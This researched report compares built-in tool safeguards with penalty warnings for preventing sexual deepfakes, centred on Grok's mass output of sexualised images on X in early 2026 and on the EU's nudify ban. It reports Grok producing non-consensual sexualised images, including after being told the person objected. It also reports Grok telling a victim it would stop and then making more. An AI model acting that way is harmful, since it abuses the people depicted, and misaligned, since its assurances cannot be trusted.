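Built-in safeguards can prevent sexual deepfakes that penalties do not, at least on the tools that have them. These safeguards are features of a tool or platform that block, slow or detect abuse, whatever the user knows or intends. Two days after Elon Musk warned Grok's users in January 2026, the chatbot was still posting thousands of sexualised pictures an hour. Such pictures became much rarer on X after the company restricted the tool. But many nudify tools have no effective safeguard, and some users blocked elsewhere may turn to them.

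### Grok before the restrictions

In late December 2025, X users could reply to somebody's photo and ask Grok to put that person in a bikini or a sexual pose, and Grok's account would post the altered picture publicly. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to the New York Times analysis *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Over the nine days from that date, Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images of all kinds, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

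Grok already had one safeguard. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* explains that the chatbot typically refused to make nudes but would alter photographs to show people in revealing clothes, so users asked for bikinis.

X first responded by warning users about penalties. On 2 January India's government ordered the company to remove unlawful images, ThePrint reports. A day later Musk and X issued the warning described earlier, which held users responsible for illegal images. X's government affairs account listed the consequences as removal of the content, permanent suspension and, where necessary, cooperation with the police. This warning had advantages over a school talk because it came from the platform's owner while people were using the tool, and it threatened a penalty that X could impose by itself.

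Ars Technica noted that X announced no change to Grok along with the warning. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account mentioned "lapses in safeguards" that needed urgent fixing. However, a chatbot can write such a post without anyone at the company having decided anything.

The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh then examined everything Grok's account posted in 24 hours. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that about 6,700 images an hour were sexually suggestive or "nudifying". Futurism dates the count to 5 and 6 January, two days after Musk's warning. The warning clearly didn't stop these images, but there is no similar count from just before it to show whether it slowed their growth.

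The scale helps to explain why. Grok posted 6,700 such images an hour, or about 160,000 a day. Even if police had opened 100 cases a day, only one image in 1,600 would have led to a case. Many altered pictures of adults in swimwear may also have been legal, so users could assume the warning didn't apply to their own requests.

Estimates of how many sexualised images Grok generated vary with the definition. Conger and colleagues had AI models sort a large sample and checked some of the results by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a smaller random sample, and The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports the figures. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the research group AI Forensics, covers a slightly earlier period.

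| Who counted | Dates of the sample | Images examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | 1–7 January | 525,000 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million posted |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 20,000 | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million of 4.6 million |
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

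These figures are based on how the pictures looked. The Center counted swimwear as sexualised, so its total would include a picture someone requested of themselves in a bikini. The 3 million figure therefore doesn't measure how many people were abused or how many pictures were abusive.

The most widely repeated figure, 23,000 sexualised images of children, is an estimate based on 101 pictures in the Center's sample. Allowing only for sampling error, the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 images child sexual abuse material, but the Center's category was broader than most legal definitions of that material.

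None of the counts shows how many users were teenagers, but little kept them out. When Common Sense Media (2026) tested Grok in January with accounts representing ages 13 to 17, the website didn't check ages and the mobile app only asked users how old they were.

### What happened when X changed the tool

On 8 January, X allowed only paying subscribers to make images through Grok's account. TechSpot found that the limit applied only to requests made in public replies to the chatbot, so people who didn't pay could still edit pictures elsewhere on X and in Grok's own app. Around 14 January, X blocked the account from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers.

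AI Forensics repeated its count on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal clothing had fallen from 53 per cent to under 10 (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026). The number of such images must have fallen by a larger proportion, because the subscription rule had already cut the total number of images.

The second count took place as X was announcing its wider block, so much of the fall had probably happened before the announcement. X may have switched on filters before announcing them, or the subscription rule may have caused most of the fall. A subscription costs money and takes time to set up, which puts off people who only wanted a quick laugh. It also lets the company identify who is paying, so part of its effect could be ordinary deterrence. People were also tiring of the joke during those two weeks, and those who had joined in during the holidays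 may have gone back to work or school.

Grok's own app and website provide a rough comparison with X. They ran on the same company's technology, and their users were subject to the same laws and could have heard the same warning from Musk, but X's restrictions didn't apply. AI Forensics found that they could still produce full nudity and sexual acts, far more explicit than anything it had found on X. Nobody outside the company could count the pictures people made there in private. Still, it's hard to explain the difference from X by anything except the restrictions.

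Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that companies can make their tools refuse harmful requests when they want to. After X announced its restrictions, nine reporters asked the Grok chatbot for altered pictures, often telling it that the person shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests, and five days later for 29 of 43, a drop small enough to be chance. Malwarebytes reports that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the identical requests.

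The reporters' requests mentioned that the person pictured objected, which made them fairly easy to refuse. A boy faking a picture of a classmate wouldn't mention her objection, and a tool can't tell from a photograph whether she consented. A rule against undressing any real person removes the need to check consent, but it also means refusing someone who wants to alter a picture of himself.

Even that rule has to be specific. Conger and colleagues found that after the January changes, Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with Musk, sued over sexual deepfakes of herself. She told CBS, in remarks that PBS broadcast, that Grok had replied that she didn't consent and that it would stop, but then made more. If her account is right, nothing in the software enforced that reply.

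The problem continued after January. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that the magazine WIRED found Grok still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women in June 2026, and that they disappeared after WIRED asked about them.

### What regulators did about Grok

Governments reacted within days. Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X to cover sexual deepfakes, as Fortune (2026) reported, and some countries banned the chatbot. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, about two days before X's wider block.

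A threat of punishment may well work better on a company than on a teenager. Grok's account posted its pictures in public, so the chance of discovery (*p* in the decision rule) was close to 100 per cent. The possible penalty (*C*) was also high, because Ofcom can fine a company £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. X also had a gain to weigh against these risks. Its head of product said on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's history, though he didn't mention the images. But X also faced criticism from all over the world, so the order of events can't prove that any regulator caused the change.

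The formal proceedings have been much slower than the changes to the tool. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open at its last update, on 14 October, without a finding on whether X broke the law. By then, Ofcom had dropped the part about protecting children from pornography. It had found that some age-restricted material remained visible to accounts whose owners had not proved they were adults, and X corrected this as soon as Ofcom raised it. Ofcom is still investigating X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images.

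British law also left a gap around the standalone Grok chatbot, which was still making explicit pictures. Ofcom said in February that the law limited its power to investigate images made by standalone chatbots, so its investigation excluded xAI, then the company behind Grok (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) summarises the statement). Ofcom could still examine how X handled the spread of such pictures.

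The European Commission had not decided its own case by 3 December 2026. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok, and that X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites a report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. The duty to assess risks is of limited use if a company can leave out its riskiest product.

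### Banning tools made for abuse

Grok is a general chatbot, so its owner could switch off one function and stay in business. The operator of a nudify tool sells that function, so it has little reason to add a safeguard unless forced to.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has tried to prevent image-based abuse by regulating AI tools. Its AI Act now bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate or sexually explicit images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) explains that providers may not offer an AI system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such images. Companies that offer general tools there, such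 as Grok, must therefore include these safeguards.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited nudify sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Many responded to the legal requirement by adding a checkbox or pop-up that asked users to confirm that the person in the photo had consented. This relies on users to be honest, and someone who wants to fake a picture of a classmate can easily tick the box anyway.

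Mantzarlis and a colleague also tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture, to avoid using a real person's photo without consent. None rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. There was no sign that any site had allowed the picture because it recognised that the person didn't exist, though this is possible in principle.

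One day is far too short a time to judge a law. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the only site that seemed to have gone was governed by Estonian law. This fits the expectation that an authority can more easily act against a company within its reach. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras". Beccaria's point about the certainty of punishment applies to operators as well as to teenagers.

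Regulators often cannot reach foreign operators, as South Korean police found with messaging platforms, but they can reach the companies those operators depend on. The Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to keep people from finding nudify apps. It describes app stores as often the main route to them. Mantzarlis found that the websites still relied on large companies for technical services, and that Meta was carrying adverts for the platform behind one of them, even though it had removed hundreds of thousands of such adverts a year earlier. The number of adverts removed measures Meta's effort, but evidence that removal prevents fakes would have to include a lasting fall in visits to the tools.

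Australia's eSafety has had some success by pursuing an operator directly. In November 2025 it announced that a British company behind several popular nudify services had withdrawn them from Australia after a formal warning. Australians had been visiting the services about 100,000 times a month. The withdrawal shows that a regulator can make a determined operator leave, though not how many of the visitors went to another site.

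### Finding and removing pictures

Most of the pictures that teenagers share are real, and the relevant safeguards for these are in phones, messaging apps and social networks. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that Britain also has a 48-hour rule. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against illegal intimate images.

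Removal limits the damage, but it comes too late to prevent the offence. A picture can go round a whole year group in a morning, and the duty to remove it begins only when the victim asks. Shultz and colleagues likewise object that the EU's rules act after the harm and rely on victims to report it.

Their own evidence concerns politicians. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That includes eight whose manipulated pictures were still online and 22 whose portrait or biography appeared on a page beside a link to an AI tool. Search engines also still listed results for 26 members on sites that no longer existed, so a person's name may keep appearing next to a site's long after the site is taken down.

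Image matching can stop people from uploading a known picture again. Software turns the picture into a short string of numbers, often called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of newly uploaded pictures. Some kinds of hash still match if someone has resized the picture slightly. The company needs only the hash, so a victim doesn't have to send the nude to a stranger. But the method can't detect a picture that nobody has reported yet, so each new fake gets through at least once.

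Nudity detection can act earlier, because it looks for nakedness in any picture. If it runs on the phone, it works even when encryption prevents the messaging company from seeing what people send. Instagram uses it in direct messages to blur suspected nudes and warn people who are about to forward one. Meta said in July 2025 that, in May, people who saw the warning decided against forwarding 45 per cent of the time. This is one of the few published figures about forwarding itself, but it includes adults and has no comparison group, and some people may have sent the picture through another app instead.

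A detector will miss some nudes and flag some harmless pictures, and because nudes are rare, even a good detector will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose pupils send 10,000 pictures, of which 50 are nudes (these numbers are invented). A detector that catches 95 per cent of nudes and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other pictures will flag about 48 nudes and 100 harmless pictures. If a flag only blurs the picture until someone taps it, this hardly matters. If it locks an account or sends a report to the police, about two out of three people affected will have done nothing wrong. The detector also can't recognise consent, so it will flag pictures that a couple exchange privately as well as a picture that a boy forwards of his ex-girlfriend.

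### Where blocked users go

The main objection to all these safeguards is displacement, meaning that people blocked from using one tool, place or method may move to another. A boy refused by one chatbot can try another, or look for a nudify tool. Mantzarlis found that at least two of the sites appeared to send photos to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The developer can't add a filter to copies already on other people's computers, and a regulator can't recall them.

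However, the Grok surge suggests that displacement is far from complete. Nudify tools existed long before December 2025, so if everyone who wanted sexualised pictures of other people had already been using them, Grok would have gained few new users. But the number of images its account posted rose 14-fold in days, once the request took a single sentence on an app that people already had open. TechSpot reports that Grok posted 6,700 such pictures an hour, while other leading websites for them together averaged 79. The comparison leaves out pictures that people made privately and never posted, so the real gap was smaller. Even so, a great many people seem to have joined in because it was easy and others were doing it, and such people are the least likely to look for another tool when the easy one stops working.

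A weaker version of the objection is harder to answer. The few people who do switch to another tool may be the most determined, and they may end up on sites that make more explicit pictures. Grok's restrictions on X could have had this effect if some users switched to the Grok app. If so, a safeguard might prevent most of the pictures but a smaller share of the harm.

Image filters also cannot prevent acts that give them nothing to check, such as showing friends a picture on a phone or insulting a classmate in words.

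### Comparing a message with a safeguard

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the choice between a penalty message and a safeguard depends on. Suppose that 1,000 teenagers would each make one sexual deepfake of a classmate this year if nobody did anything. The share that a message prevents is

$$M = r \times m$$

where *r* is the share of these teenagers it reaches and *m* is the share of those reached whom it persuades. The share that a safeguard prevents is

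$$S = c \times b \times (1 - d)$$

where *c* is the share of attempts that begin on a tool with the safeguard, *b* is the share of those attempts it blocks, and *d* is the share of blocked users who succeed with another tool.

If the message reaches 80 per cent of 1,000 people who would each make a fake, and persuades 10 per cent of those it reaches, it prevents 80 fakes. If 60 per cent of the 1,000 attempts begin on a tool with the safeguard, and the safeguard blocks 90 per cent of those, it blocks 540 attempts. If 30 per cent of the blocked users then succeed with another tool, they make 162 fakes, so the safeguard prevents 378. The table changes one assumption at a time.

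| Case | Fakes the message prevents | Fakes the safeguard prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 378 |
| 90% of blocked users succeed elsewhere | 80 | 54 |
| Only 10% of attempts begin on a tool with the safeguard | 80 | 63 |
| The message persuades half of those it reaches | 400 | 378 |

If the other numbers stay the same, the safeguard does better unless more than 85 per cent of blocked users succeed elsewhere, or fewer than about 13 per cent of attempts begin on a tool that has it. The filter's success rate matters much less. If it blocked only half the attempts, it would still prevent 210 fakes.

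The assumption that a school talk persuades 10 per cent is probably generous, given that the Australian police talk barely changed what pupils believed about getting caught. Persuading half would exceed any effect found in the trials of lessons or on-screen warnings. A 90 per cent block rate looks achievable for a company that tries, judging by how Grok's competitors did in the Reuters test. The assumptions about *c* and *d* are the hardest to defend. The millions of visits to nudify sites show that many attempts begin on tools with no safeguard, but not what share of teenagers' attempts do. The use of such tools is the best argument for acting against app stores and adverts, because a teenager who never finds a nudify tool is more likely to try a mainstream one that will block the request.

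Using the message and the safeguard together can prevent more fakes than either alone, but usually fewer than the sum of their separate effects. The message prevents 80 fakes, and if it is equally likely to deter people whether or not the safeguard would have stopped them, the safeguard prevents 37.8 per cent of the remaining 920. The total is then 428, compared with a sum of 458. It could be as low as 378 if the message deters only half-hearted users who would have given up at the first refusal. That seems quite likely, since they are the easiest people to influence by either method.

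Safeguards and legal messages can also strengthen each other. When a tool refuses a request, the user can give up or look elsewhere, and the tool could show a short notice at that moment that the picture would be illegal wherever he made it. If the message still persuaded its original 80 and also cut the share who succeed elsewhere from 30 to 20 per cent, the two together would prevent 477 fakes, more than the sum of their separate effects.

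The safeguard does not prevent a boy from showing a real nude on his phone to the friend beside him. In that case *c* is zero, so even a message that persuades one pupil in ten is worth having.
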